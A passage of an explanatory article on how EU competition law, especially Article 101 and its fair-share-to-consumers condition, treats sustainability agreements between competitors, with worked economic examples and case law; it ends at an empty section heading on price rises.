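# Sustainability agreements between competitors and the fair-share-to-consumers test in EU competition law

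## What does EU competition law forbid, and what can it exempt?

A sustainability agreement is an agreement between competing firms that pursues an environmental, social or other sustainability objective. For example, supermarkets might agree to stop selling eggs from caged hens, or appliance makers might agree to drop their least efficient washing machines. Such an agreement can do much good but still raise prices, so it may fall under the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition. The ban has an exception for agreements that meet four conditions. One of these, the fair-share test, requires that consumers in the affected market gain at least as much as they lose from the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether this condition suits agreements that mostly benefit people other than the buyers. Writers on artificial intelligence have encountered the same law when asking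 whether AI developers may cooperate on safety.

### Why the EU bans cartels

A cartel is an agreement between competitors to stop competing on something that matters to their customers, such as price or which customers each firm serves. Suppose three firms make the same detergent at a cost of €10 a bottle, including a normal return on capital. Competition holds the price at €10, and 1,000 customers buy a bottle each week. No firm can charge €12 on its own, because its customers would go to the other two. If all three agree to charge €12, perhaps 800 customers still buy a bottle each week and 200 go without.

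The 800 customers who still buy pay €2 more each, which transfers €1,600 a week to the firms. The 200 who stop buying valued a bottle at between €10 and €12, say €11 on average, so they lose about €1 each, or €200 in total, which nobody gains. Altogether, customers lose €1,800 a week and the firms gain €1,600.

Cartels often divide up customers instead of fixing prices. In April 2026 the Italian competition authority fined three makers of own-label savoury snacks about €23.3 million in total for sharing out the supply to large retailers, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, calls cartels the most flagrant example of conduct that infringes the ban.

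### What the ban covers

The ban is Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. It prohibits any agreement between undertakings, any decision of an association of undertakings and any concerted practice that could affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. Five examples follow in the text:

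- fixing prices or other trading conditions;
- limiting or controlling production, markets, technical development or investment;
- sharing markets or sources of supply;
- treating trading partners unequally in equivalent transactions;
- making a contract depend on obligations that have nothing to do with it.

Limits on production matter most for sustainability, because an agreement to withdraw a polluting product can look like an agreement to produce less.

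Most of the definitions come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), usually called the Horizontal Guidelines because they concern firms at the same level of the supply chain. An undertaking is any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status or financing, so a foundation that sells something counts. An agreement exists once two or more undertakings have expressed a common will to cooperate. In a concerted practice, firms reach no agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competing. The Commission uses "agreement" as shorthand that includes concerted practices.

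Two firms are actual competitors if they are active in the same product market and the same area. A firm is a potential competitor if it would probably make the investments needed to enter that market within a short period. The Commission's regulations on joint research and on specialisation set this period at three years at most. A merely theoretical chance of entry is not enough. A parent company and the subsidiary it controls form a single undertaking, so they cannot form a cartel with each other.

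The relevant market is the set of products and places within which an authority assesses competition and harm to consumers. It roughly includes whatever buyers would switch to if the price rose. Cage eggs and free-range eggs, for example, belong to the same market if shoppers would readily switch between them, but to separate markets if few would. The market's boundary is especially important for a sustainability agreement because the "consumers" who must receive a fair share are the parties' customers and later purchasers of the product. People living downstream of a factory are not included unless they also buy what it makes.

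How much an authority has to prove depends on whether an agreement restricts competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that an authority need not examine its effects on the market; the detergent makers' agreement on €12 is the textbook case. To identify such a restriction, authorities and courts consider the agreement's content, its objectives, and its economic and legal context. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the category strictly, so either solid experience must show that agreements of this type do harm, or the agreement's particular features must reveal it. The parties' intentions may count as evidence, but an authority need not prove them or show a direct link to consumer prices.

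If an agreement does not restrict competition by object, the authority must show that it does so by effect. It must compare the market with the one that would have existed without the agreement, and find appreciable harm, actual or likely, to price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Harm is generally not considered appreciable if the competitors together hold no more than 10% of any affected market, but a small market share is no defence for a restriction by object.

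### The exemption

Article 101(2) makes prohibited agreements automatically void, which means that no party can enforce them in court. Article 101(3) then lifts the prohibition from agreements, or whole categories of agreements, that meet all of four conditions. In the order of the Treaty text they are:

1. The agreement must help to improve the production or distribution of goods, or to promote technical or economic progress.
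2. It must do this "while allowing consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit".
3. It must not impose restrictions on the firms that are not indispensable to those objectives.
4. It must not put the firms in a position to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The European Commission assesses whether a restriction is indispensable before it assesses whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. This order makes sense because only the gains from indispensable restrictions count towards that share. The Commission reads "fair share" to mean that consumers must at least be compensated for the harm the agreement does them; gains that the firms keep do not count. The detergent buyers would therefore have to receive benefits worth at least €1,800 a week. In principle, even a restriction by object can be exempted if the parties show that it meets all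 four conditions.

Lawyers do not entirely agree on whether an agreement's benefits are weighed against its harms only under Article 101(3) or also under Article 101(1). The Commission's position is that this happens only under Article 101(3). Bellis (2023), a Brussels competition lawyer, argues in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU in the Assessment of Sustainability* that since 2004 the Commission has been able to do under Article 101(1) the balancing it used to do under Article 101(3). The Commission seems to be right on the formal point, since it can cite the Court's 2020 judgment in *Generics (UK)* against any general weighing under Article 101(1). But the same judgment requires authorities to consider proven and significant pro-competitive effects when they decide whether an agreement is a restriction by object, so a little of the weighing does happen under Article 101(1).

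In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes it as the counterpart of Article 101(1). Read literally, Section 1 would prohibit a great many ordinary contracts, and the courts have developed two standards for applying it. Under the per se rule, certain kinds of agreement, especially price fixing between competitors, are automatically illegal, and the court hears no justification. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The statute has no counterpart to Article 101(3), so it gives defendants no list of conditions to satisfy and no exemption for benefiting consumers or promoting progress.

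### Who has to prove what, and the price of a mistake

Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009), the consolidated text of a regulation adopted in December 2002, divides the burden of proof. Whoever alleges an infringement must prove that the agreement falls under Article 101(1), and firms that claim the exemption must prove that they meet the conditions of Article 101(3). If the evidence on any one condition is inconclusive, the claim for exemption fails. This makes sustainability agreements hard to defend, because a price increase may show up within weeks, while an environmental benefit such as a cleaner river may take years to appear and may never be measured.

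Under Article 1 of the regulation, an agreement caught by the prohibition is lawful if it meets the conditions for exemption and unlawful if it does not, with no prior decision needed in either case. Firms therefore judge their own agreements at their own risk (self-assessment), and may learn that they were wrong only when an authority or a claimant challenges the agreement.

If firms wrongly judge their agreement to be lawful, the agreement is void, and the Commission can order them to end the infringement and fine them. According to the ECBA, an association of European criminal lawyers, the fine can range from zero to 10% of a company's total turnover in the preceding business year. Hua and Belfield specify that this means worldwide turnover. The ceiling is therefore based on everything the company sells, not just the product in the agreement. A group with sales of €5 billion, of which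 €100 million come from that product, faces a maximum fine of €500 million, five times its sales of the product. A maximum that high can worry a company's lawyers even if few fines come near it.

Besides fines, companies can face private claims for damages, which Hua and Belfield note can be much larger. In their example, the British case *Merricks v Mastercard*, the claimant sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, although the Commission decision behind the case had imposed no fine. The rules can also reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU. Hua and Belfield also argue that legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even if no authority ever opens a case. Bellis reports that some companies, which he does not name, have publicly blamed the 2023 guidelines for discouraging them from any sustainability project with competitors.

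The regulation may change. The Commission began a review in March 2022, published its evaluation in September 2024 and opened a public consultation in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids*. The Commission found that the regulation's results were broadly positive, but it wants to modernise parts of it. Much of the attention has been on the Commission's powers to inspect company premises and data.

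### Which texts bind whom

Firms assessing their own agreements rely heavily on the Commission's guidelines, which rank lowest among the relevant texts. The Treaty ranks highest. The Court of Justice has final authority over its meaning, and national courts must follow the Court. A Council regulation such as Regulation 1/2003 governs procedure and cannot change the Treaty's conditions. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to apply the law, but they do not bind the courts, and the Commission accepts in them that the Court may interpret Article 101 differently. Article 16 of Regulation 1/2003 forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement, but this rule does not cover guidelines. A firm that followed the guidelines fully could therefore still lose in court if the judge interpreted the Treaty differently.

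In *Wouters* (2002) and related judgments, the Court also held that a restriction may fall outside Article 101(1) altogether if it is inherent in the pursuit of a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. The Commission mentions these cases only in a footnote in its sustainability guidance, but Bellis thinks they are a more promising basis than Article 101(3) for agreements with collective benefits.

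An individual decision would give firms more legal certainty, and they could once request one. As Bellis recounts, the Commission of the 1960s regarded any limit on a party's freedom of action as a restriction of competition. Even a manufacturer's promise to supply only one distributor in an area needed an exemption, which only the Commission could grant. Firms notified tens of thousands of agreements. The Commission could not decide them one by one, so the Council empowered it to issue block exemptions, regulations that clear a whole category of agreements at once. When the Commission did decide individually, it checked the four conditions perfunctorily and with little economic analysis. Regulation 1/2003 ended notification from May 2004 and let national authorities and courts apply Article 101(3). That same spring, the Commission issued general guidelines that recast the conditions in economic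 terms, interpreting "progress" as efficiency gains and "fair share" as passing those gains on to consumers.

Bellis counts no individual Commission decision since then that rests on Article 101(3), and he concludes that the paragraph has become a dead letter. That is somewhat overstated, because block exemptions still rest on the paragraph and cover a good deal of ordinary cooperation. According to EuPC's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023), competitors may rely on the horizontal exemptions with combined market shares of up to 25% for joint research and development, and up to 20% for specialisation or joint production. Bellis's count also leaves out national authorities and courts. Still, it means that when he wrote in December 2023, the Commission had never used its modern version of the four conditions to clear a particular agreement,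 on sustainability or anything else. The Commission had explained the conditions, but firms had no example of it applying them.

### How sustainability entered the guidelines

The Commission's 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors had a chapter on environmental agreements. The Commission dropped the chapter in 2010 and restored it in 2023 as chapter 9 of the Horizontal Guidelines, widening its scope from the environment to sustainability in general. The conditions in the Treaty stayed the same throughout, so these changes did not affect whether an agreement to phase out a pollutant was lawful, but firms had less help judging this between 2010 and 2023.

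In chapter 9, the European Commission describes sustainable development, "in broad terms", as society's ability to use today's resources while leaving later generations able to meet their needs. This covers economic, environmental and social development, including labour and human rights. The Commission's list of objectives includes cutting greenhouse gas emissions and pollution, ensuring a living income, reducing food waste, making it easier to eat healthily, and protecting animal welfare. The list ends in "etc.", so almost any respectable public purpose could fall within it.

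The Commission can use such a wide definition because competitors whose agreement restricts competition cannot escape Article 101(1) simply by pointing to a sustainability objective. Sustainability agreements are not a separate legal category. For example, a joint project to develop a production process that uses less energy is also a research agreement, and it can benefit from the block exemption for research if it meets the terms. Where chapter 9 and another chapter of the guidelines conflict, the firms may generally rely on whichever favours them more.

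## Do firms need an agreement to supply a public benefit?

Companies that want to cooperate on sustainability usually argue that a first-mover disadvantage keeps each of them from acting alone. This is the loss a firm expects if it alone adopts a costlier, more responsible practice. For example, a soap maker that switches to a cleaner but costlier ingredient may lose customers to rivals that keep the old one. If the argument is right, an agreement can deliver a benefit that competition cannot. Otherwise, the firms would either have made the change anyway or have some other reason for wanting to agree.

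Such losses do happen. In 2018 the supermarket chain Lidl tried to sell only Fairtrade bananas in its German and Swiss stores, according to *When to give the green light to green agreements*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. Other chains did not follow, too few shoppers cared about the difference, and Lidl brought the cheaper bananas back.

### Two rivals and a cleaner ingredient

Suppose two rival soap makers each choose between a dirty and a clean ingredient. If both use the dirty one, each earns €10 million a year. If only one switches to the clean one, it earns €6 million and its rival earns €13 million, because customers move to the cheaper soap. If both switch, each earns €11 million, perhaps because the clean ingredient becomes much cheaper when both buy it in bulk.

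Neither firm will switch to the clean ingredient alone. If a firm expects its rival to keep using the dirty ingredient, switching would cut its own profit from 10 to 6. If it expects its rival to switch, it still earns more by not switching, 13 instead of 11. So both keep using the dirty ingredient and earn 10, although each would earn 11 if both switched. An agreement can get them both to switch, provided each can check on the other, since either could still earn 13 by secretly going back to the dirty ingredient.

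Now suppose that each firm would earn only €9 million if both went clean. Neither would still go clean alone, but an agreement to do so would now cost each firm €1 million a year. They have no commercial reason to sign it unless it brings them something else, such as a higher price. If they used their meetings about the ingredient to agree on a price that added €2 million to each firm's profit, each would earn €11 million again. The extra money would come from their customers, as in any other cartel. If the pollution does enough damage, society may still want both firms to go clean, but it would need a law or a tax to make them.

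Before any agreement, the two markets look the same to an authority. Both firms are dirty, and both can truthfully say that going first would cost them €4 million. The authority therefore has to estimate what each firm would earn if both were clean and still set their prices independently. It can look at how much the ingredient adds to costs, how many customers would stop buying, and the firms' internal forecasts. A forecast that works only with a wider profit margin on each bottle is a bad sign, but a higher price alone is not, because firms normally charge more when their costs rise, even without an agreement.

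Lidl's experience with bananas shows what happens when one firm switches alone, not whether German supermarkets would have earned more or less if all of them had switched. Bellis reports that companies blame the 2023 guidelines for discouraging them, but their complaints are hard to interpret for the same reason. Oxera describes a "virtue-signalling" outcome in which firms blame the first-mover disadvantage and competition law, although they would rather not change.

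Oxera also describes a market in which an agreement would make things worse. Suppose shoppers like clean soap so much that a lone clean firm earns 13 and its dirty rival 6, while two clean firms earn 9 each because the ingredient is expensive. Each firm then goes clean whatever the other does, so under competition both earn 9. If they could, they would agree to stay dirty and earn 10 each. Oxera's real example is the agreement between carmakers to limit a technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, for which the Commission imposed fines of €875 million in 2021.

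| Market | Both dirty | One clean, one dirty | Both clean | Result without an agreement | What the firms would agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement helps | 10 each | Clean 6, dirty 13 | 11 each | Both dirty | Both clean |
| No reason to sign | 10 each | Clean 6, dirty 13 | 9 each | Both dirty | Nothing, unless they can also raise prices |
| Agreement does harm | 10 each | Clean 13, dirty 6 | 9 each | Both clean | Both dirty |

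### When regulation has already solved the problem

The European Commission treats negative externalities, which are harms that producers or buyers cause to others and do not sufficiently take into account, as a market failure. It considers that collective action can correct this failure, "primarily" through public policy and only secondarily through agreements between firms. An agreement may be unnecessary, in its view, where pollution standards, taxes or emissions trading already address the harm.

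If the law already requires each firm to do something, the Commission does not accept that firms need a restrictive agreement in order to comply. In the soap example, once a law requires the clean ingredient, no rival can lawfully earn 13 by using the dirty one, so no firm has to fear switching first. The Commission may still accept an agreement that aims for a standard substantially higher than the legal one, or one that lets firms reach the legal goal sooner or more cheaply together, if the law leaves room for that.

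Emissions trading adds a difficulty. The EU issues a limited number of emission allowances, so when one company pollutes less, others can use the allowances it frees. Total emissions then stay the same unless the EU also withdraws allowances, which the Commission calls the waterbed effect. Dutch energy companies ran into this problem when they agreed to close five coal power plants with about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority found that other polluters would use the freed allowances and concluded that the remaining benefits were too small to make up for higher electricity prices (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017, *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*).

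Where no law applies, the Commission expects each firm to decide for itself how to become more sustainable. If customers want sustainable products, an agreement is generally not indispensable, though it may be if it gets results faster or at lower cost. The Commission's example of a first-mover disadvantage is a company that pays to launch a sustainable product and explain its qualities to the public. Competitors then bring out their own versions and benefit from demand they did not pay to create (free-riding). The Commission accepts that an agreement may be necessary to prevent this "in an initial phase". Lidl had a different problem. It lost because too few customers wanted the product at that price, which left little demand for rivals to take advantage of.

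The Commission mentions two more obstacles. A single firm may be too small to cover the fixed costs of setting up and monitoring a label. Customers may also misjudge a change. For example, they may think a smaller box holds less when the contents are the same, so a manufacturer may hesitate to shrink its packaging before its rivals do.

### Why coordinated firms may do less

Schinkel and Spiegel ask what happens when buyers do care about sustainability. In their model two firms first choose how much to invest in it and then how much to produce. The price of firm 1's product is

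p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

where a is a constant that reflects demand, v₁ is the extra amount buyers will pay per unit because firm 1's product is more sustainable, and q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more alike the products are. Firm 1 pays rv₁²/2 for its investment, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Firm 2 faces the same equations with the numbers exchanged. Both firms care only about profit.

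The firms may compete on both investment and output, coordinate only investment, coordinate only output, or coordinate both. The table applies Schinkel and Spiegel's formulas to a market in which a exceeds the unit cost of production by €100, γ is 0.5 and r is 2. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

| What the firms coordinate | Sustainability (v, € per unit) | Output per firm | Consumer surplus (€) | Profit per firm (€) |
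|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 51 | 3,878 | 1,850 |
| Investment in sustainability | 19 | 48 | 3,401 | 1,905 |
| Output | 33 | 44 | 2,963 | 1,852 |
| Both | 20 | 40 | 2,400 | 2,000 |

Firms that coordinate only their investments, as they usually do in a sustainability agreement, end up with the least sustainable products. A firm that improves its product takes customers from its rival. When firms decide separately, they ignore this loss to the rival, but when they decide together, they take it into account and invest less. The firms save money, while buyers get worse products and about 12% less consumer surplus than under competition.

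Coordinating output, by contrast, increases investment. It raises the profit on each sale, so the firms compete harder to attract buyers by being more sustainable. But they also produce less, and in this example consumer surplus falls by about 24%. The result depends on the firms investing before they settle their output. Schinkel and Spiegel cite an earlier model by Myles and Hashimzade (2014) in which firms choose prices and environmental investments at the same time and a cartel invests less.

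Neither kind of agreement produces more sustainability than competition if it must also pass the fair-share test. Firms that coordinate investment can leave buyers no worse off only by providing the same €27 of sustainability as under competition. Firms that coordinate output would have to produce as much as under competition, and they would then invest only about €25. Under competition, a firm invests partly because a better product makes its rival cut output, but it loses this incentive once the test fixes how much both must produce.

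The exception is when the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap, because coordinating output can then benefit buyers as well. In *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) allow investments to also change the cost of making each unit. They find that whenever coordinating output benefits buyers, the firms earn less than under competition, so no firm would volunteer for such an agreement.

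Schinkel and Treuren reach similar conclusions in a more general model, summarised in *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). In this model, every agreement that is profitable for firms makes consumers worse off, and consumers lose more than the firms gain. The firms therefore cannot use the proceeds to compensate consumers fully, which the fair-share test requires. The results hold under several changes to the model, including firms that compete on price and firms that want to act responsibly for its own sake. The published version, *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024), adds that a stricter legal standard combined with continued competition always leaves consumers and firms better off in total.

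Schinkel and Treuren say their findings fit empirical studies that link more competition to more responsible conduct. The slides for a talk, *Sustainability and Competition Policy* (Schinkel, 2023), list work by Aghion and colleagues (2020) among the empirical studies of competition. Such a link is only indirect evidence about sustainability agreements, because firms that compete hard on price can still agree on an ingredient.

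The models also assume that making a product sustainable raises what buyers will pay by more than it raises unit costs. Otherwise, the firms in Schinkel and Spiegel's model have no reason to invest, though they might still do so if it let them defend a cartel as serving the public interest. This is the situation in the soap makers' second market, where the clean ingredient is profitable only if it comes with a higher price.

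### What supporters of cooperation reply

Schinkel and colleagues cite Kingston (2011) and Holmes (2020) among the supporters of green cooperation, who think competition policy should do more to promote sustainability. According to Oxera, lawyers and academics on this side accept that good regulation would be the best solution but consider it politically unrealistic on the scale that climate change requires. On this view, if an authority rejects an agreement because a law would work better, the law may never be passed.

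This is a fair objection to comparing agreements with an ideal legal standard, since somebody has to enact the standard. It does not refute the prediction that firms will agree to do less once they are allowed to coordinate. Schinkel also worries that agreements give governments an excuse not to act, citing the Dutch supermarkets' agreement on chicken welfare.

Supporters also point to economies of scale. *Green antitrust conundrum* (2024) reports their argument that strict enforcement may slow the adoption of green practices because a cleaner process can be too expensive for one company at low volume. This is easier to check than a claim about corporate goodwill, because suppliers can quote prices for different volumes. It also fits the soap makers' first market, where both firms gain from buying the ingredient in bulk.

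Practising lawyers complain more about the guidance itself. Bellis thinks it does not help companies planning ambitious projects that mostly benefit society at large. The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the Commission never explains how to assess whether a sustainability standard raises prices "significantly", even though higher costs often cause the first-mover disadvantage. A company may therefore be convinced that it needs an agreement but not know how large a price increase its lawyers can defend.

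### When one firm's effort helps its rivals

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a firm gains or loses when its rival becomes cleaner. In the first soap market, a dirty firm's profit rises from 10 to 13 when its rival goes clean, and a clean firm's rises from 6 to 11. In the third market, a firm loses 4 when its rival goes clean, whether it is dirty or clean itself. Firms that benefit from each other's efforts do too little on their own and would agree to do more, while firms that are harmed by each other's efforts would agree to do less.

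Schinkel and Spiegel's main results apply when a firm's investment does not make its rival's product more valuable to buyers. They then add a spillover, s, the amount by which each euro of extra value in one firm's product raises what buyers will pay for the other's. Coordinating investment produces more sustainability than competition once s exceeds γ/2, which is 25 cents per euro in the example above. Above about 37 cents, it also produces more than coordinating output does. The spillover has to be larger when the products are more alike, because an improvement then takes more customers from the rival.

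Oxera suggests several sources of spillovers. Firms may share costs. In a case on which Oxera advised, two Czech mobile operators pooled their networks and needed seven sites instead of ten. Firms may also share a reputation, as airlines do when travellers begin to feel ashamed of flying. They may share a fear of clumsy regulation or of climate change itself, or their managers may sincerely care about the environment. But sincere concern creates no spillover if managers care only about their own company's record, because they then gain nothing when a competitor improves.

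Schinkel accepts that substantial spillovers can change the result, but he applies a stricter test for a real first-mover disadvantage. Well-meaning executives, altruism and even an existential threat are not enough to establish one. There must be an obstacle that no firm would overcome under competition because it would gain too little by acting alone, and cooperation must be able to remove it. He also asks why firms would join such an agreement when each could stay out and still benefit from the others' efforts. This problem is hard to avoid in an industry with twenty firms, where the agreement may work well enough without any one of them.

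He suggests that an authority ask whether the industry is really stuck, whether an agreement would move it to a greener position, and whether it would need the agreement to stay there. The answer to the last question affects how long an exemption should run. If the industry's problem was the cost of introducing customers to a new product, the agreement can end once customers know the product. The soap makers in the first market would need their agreement for longer, because each could still earn 13 instead of 11 by returning to the dirty ingredient.

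## Which sustainability agreements need no exemption?

The soap makers need an exemption only if their agreement restricts competition. Many sustainability agreements fall outside the ban because they barely affect competition. A few may fall outside it because they serve a public aim that justifies the restriction, or because the state required the firms to make them.

### Agreements that leave competition alone

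The European Commission sees no competition problem in agreements that do not affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation. Some of these concern only how companies run their own premises. For example, rival banks could agree to remove single-use plastics from their offices, heat the buildings less or print fewer internal documents.

Competitors may also set up a database of suppliers that pay living wages, or of suppliers that do not, as long as no firm has to buy from the former or avoid the latter. The database must not reveal which suppliers each firm uses or plans to use, because that would help rivals predict each other's moves. A joint campaign to inform shoppers about the environmental harm of what they buy is generally allowed too, unless it amounts to joint advertising of particular products.

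The Commission allows more when an agreement aims only to secure compliance with a binding international treaty, for example on child labour, tropical timber or certain pollutants. Firms may then agree to stop making or importing a product. The treaty's requirements must be sufficiently precise, and a state that signed it must have failed to implement or enforce it fully. A ban on logging a named species is probably precise enough, but a general commitment to limit global warming probably is not, because it does not specify what any one firm has to stop doing.

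This can be reconciled with the Commission's view that firms need no restrictive agreement to obey the law. Here the state is not fully enforcing the rule, so a firm that obeys it can lose sales to rivals that do not.

### The soft safe harbour

Competitors often want to agree on requirements for their products or processes, such as replacing a plastic or giving animals more space. The European Commission calls these agreements sustainability standards. A standard that meets the conditions of the Commission's soft safe harbour is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. An agreement to limit how much the firms produce does not count as a standard. Firms restrict competition by object if they agree on how to pass the costs of a standard on to customers, or if they press firms outside the agreement to stop selling non-compliant products.

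A standard must meet all six of these conditions:

1. The firms develop the standard openly, and every interested competitor can take part. Otherwise a few large firms could write requirements that suit their own factories and not their rivals'.
2. Firms that do not want the standard have no direct or indirect obligation to follow it. They can go on selling products that meet only the legal requirements, so the participants cannot force cheaper alternatives out of the shops.
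3. The participants may bind each other to the standard but remain free to do better. Without this freedom they could agree to hold back improvements, as the carmakers did with diesel exhaust.
4. They exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard requires. This keeps a discussion about ingredients from turning into one about prices.
5. Every firm has effective access to the finished standard on equal terms, including any label, and can adopt it later. The founders therefore cannot keep a popular label to themselves.
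6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants together hold no more than 20% of any market it affects. Buyers then either lose little or can find plenty of alternatives.

Colangelo notes in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* that the Commission added the 20% alternative only in the final version of the guidelines. The draft had a seventh condition, a system for monitoring compliance. The Commission dropped this condition, but monitoring still counts as evidence that firms are really pursuing a sustainability aim.

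The safe harbour is "soft" because a standard that fails a condition may still be lawful, and an authority can still intervene against one that meets them all. It could do so if, for instance, several groups of firms adopt separate standards that together raise prices significantly.

In the European Commission's first example, breakfast cereal makers have enlarged their boxes for years because shoppers think a bigger box is a better buy. Since all of them did it, none gained much market share, and they used about 15% more packaging than they needed. They now agree to limit the excess to 3%. A box that needs 100 grams of card used to take about 115 and now takes at most 103, roughly a tenth less. Packaging makes up 6% of the wholesale price, so the saving lowers that price by about half a per cent. The agreement covers the entire market, well above the 20% threshold, so it qualifies only because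 prices do not rise. The makers also publish their decision, exchange no sensitive information and remain free to cut their packaging further.

The second example qualifies because the participants' market share is low. A non-governmental organisation and several traders create a label for tropical fruit from growers who pay living wages and use no child labour. The labelled fruit costs more than other fruit, but the traders' combined share ranges from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes. They exchange no information on purchase prices, costs, volumes or margins, and they agree on no minimum price or surcharge. They can also sell fruit without the label, so shoppers who do not want to pay for better wages can still buy other fruit, perhaps from the same trader.

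The mango traders are already at the 20% limit, which counts all the mangoes they sell, not only the labelled ones. If one more trader joined, the label would fall outside the safe harbour, even if that trader labelled only a few crates. Shoppers would have as much choice as before. The label would probably still be lawful, because the Commission thinks competition is unlikely to suffer when firms can also sell products without the label. But the traders would need an individual assessment to be sure.

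Colangelo reports that Germany's competition authority has made a similar distinction in real cases. In 2022 it raised no concerns about a voluntary standard among retailers for living wages in the banana trade, which involved no compulsory minimum prices and no exchange of prices or margins. But it treated a proposed industry-wide milk surcharge, meant to help farmers pay for changes in agriculture, as price fixing.

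Schinkel doubts that leaving firms free to exceed the agreed standard achieves much. In a comment on the Commission's draft, quoted by Colangelo, he argues that firms in a sustainability agreement all want to keep to the lower common standard. A firm that did more would be cheating on the others, much as a cartel member cheats by cutting its price. This is a serious weakness because none of the six conditions requires the standard to be better than what competition would have produced. A standard so weak that it costs firms nothing won't raise prices either, so it can easily meet the price condition. This is less of a problem under the 20% alternative, because the participants still face rivals with at least 80% of the market.

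A standard that falls outside the safe harbour may still not restrict competition. In another of the European Commission's examples, manufacturers with 70% of sales agree on recommended fat levels for processed food, and a national advertising campaign makes it likely that the whole industry will follow them. The fattiest products may no longer be available. The Commission still considers a restriction unlikely, because the manufacturers continue to compete on price, size and taste, and may even compete to offer the least fat.

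### Restrictions that serve a public aim

In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld a Dutch Bar rule banning partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule restricted competition, since such partnerships could have offered clients both services together. But according to the CJEU's press release, the Bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession, and could conclude that no less restrictive rule would do. The Court applied the same reasoning to the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules in *Meca-Medina* (2006) (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024).

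The CJEU restated the doctrine in July 2026 in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV*, a case about the German football federation's rules on players' agents. An agreement can escape Article 101(1) if it pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive. Its restrictions must be suited to that aim, and there must be no less restrictive measure that would work as well. Their effects on competition must also be proportionate to the aim, and in particular they must not eliminate all competition.

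Under *Wouters*, the Court does not require a fair share for consumers. If detergent makers agree to drop an ingredient that poisons a river in a country where they sell nothing, their customers may gain too little to satisfy Article 101(3), but protecting the river might be enough for the agreement to need no exemption.

However, the Court ruled in *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about football governing bodies' control over new competitions, that the doctrine does not cover restrictions by object. Before that, a court could clear an agreement under *Wouters* without asking whether it restricted competition by object or by effect, according to *Changing the law without admitting it* on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog. Now the court must first rule out a restriction by object. Detergent makers who agreed to produce less would therefore probably fail at that step, however badly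 they polluted the river, while makers who only agreed to change an ingredient would have a better chance.

A good aim does little to keep an agreement out of the by-object category. In April 2020, Portuguese football clubs agreed not to hire each other's players if those players had ended their contracts because of the pandemic. In *LPFP v Autoridade da Concorrência* (2026), the CJEU held that the pandemic did not in itself justify an exception. But it allowed the Portuguese court to consider that the agreement also helped competition on the pitch, by keeping teams stable until the season resumed. The CJEU distinguished this from aims that may be legitimate but are neutral for competition, which seem to include aims such as a cleaner river.

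The European Commission is more generous. If firms show that sustainability is the main object of their agreement, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects. But the Court's interpretation of the law prevails over the Commission's, so firms would be unwise to rely on this approach for an agreement that looks much like a cartel.

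It is also uncertain how far ordinary companies can use *Wouters*. The German court that referred the agents' case to the CJEU observed that the doctrine had so far been applied only to the rules of professional bodies and sports organisations. The CJEU's own wording, however, covers any agreement between undertakings. Its press release on the Portuguese case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), adds that keeping competitions regular could in principle justify the clubs' agreement, if it is not a restriction by object. But football clubs, unlike soap makers, need each other to produce what they sell.

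The CJEU also requires courts to examine separately each set of provisions with a distinct aim or effect, so a necessary rule about an ingredient would not justify a rule about prices in the same agreement.

### When the state encourages or requires an agreement

A minister's approval does not make an agreement lawful. The European Commission applies Article 101 even if public authorities know about a sustainability agreement, help to bring it about or encourage it, as long as the firms can still decide for themselves. But firms are not liable if a public authority compels them to make the agreement. For example, supermarkets that agree to stop selling cage eggs because a minister urged them to are liable for their agreement, but they would not be if a law ordered them to agree on a common date for removing the eggs.

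The Commission also excludes liability where public authorities "reinforce the effect" of an agreement. This is harder to apply, because a government campaign in favour of the agreement might count as reinforcement or merely as encouragement.

A private body's rules can fall outside competition law if the state has expressly given it the power to make them, requires it to act in the general interest and keeps effective control over it. In the agents' case, the German government told the CJEU that it had not expressly authorised the football federation. A trade association with only a ministry's informal support would presumably not qualify for this exclusion either.

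In the US, four carmakers faced a cartel investigation even though they had made their agreement with a public authority. As Colangelo recounts, they agreed with California in 2019 to cut average emissions below the national standard. The Department of Justice opened the investigation that September and closed it in February 2020 without bringing charges.

### How much may prices rise?

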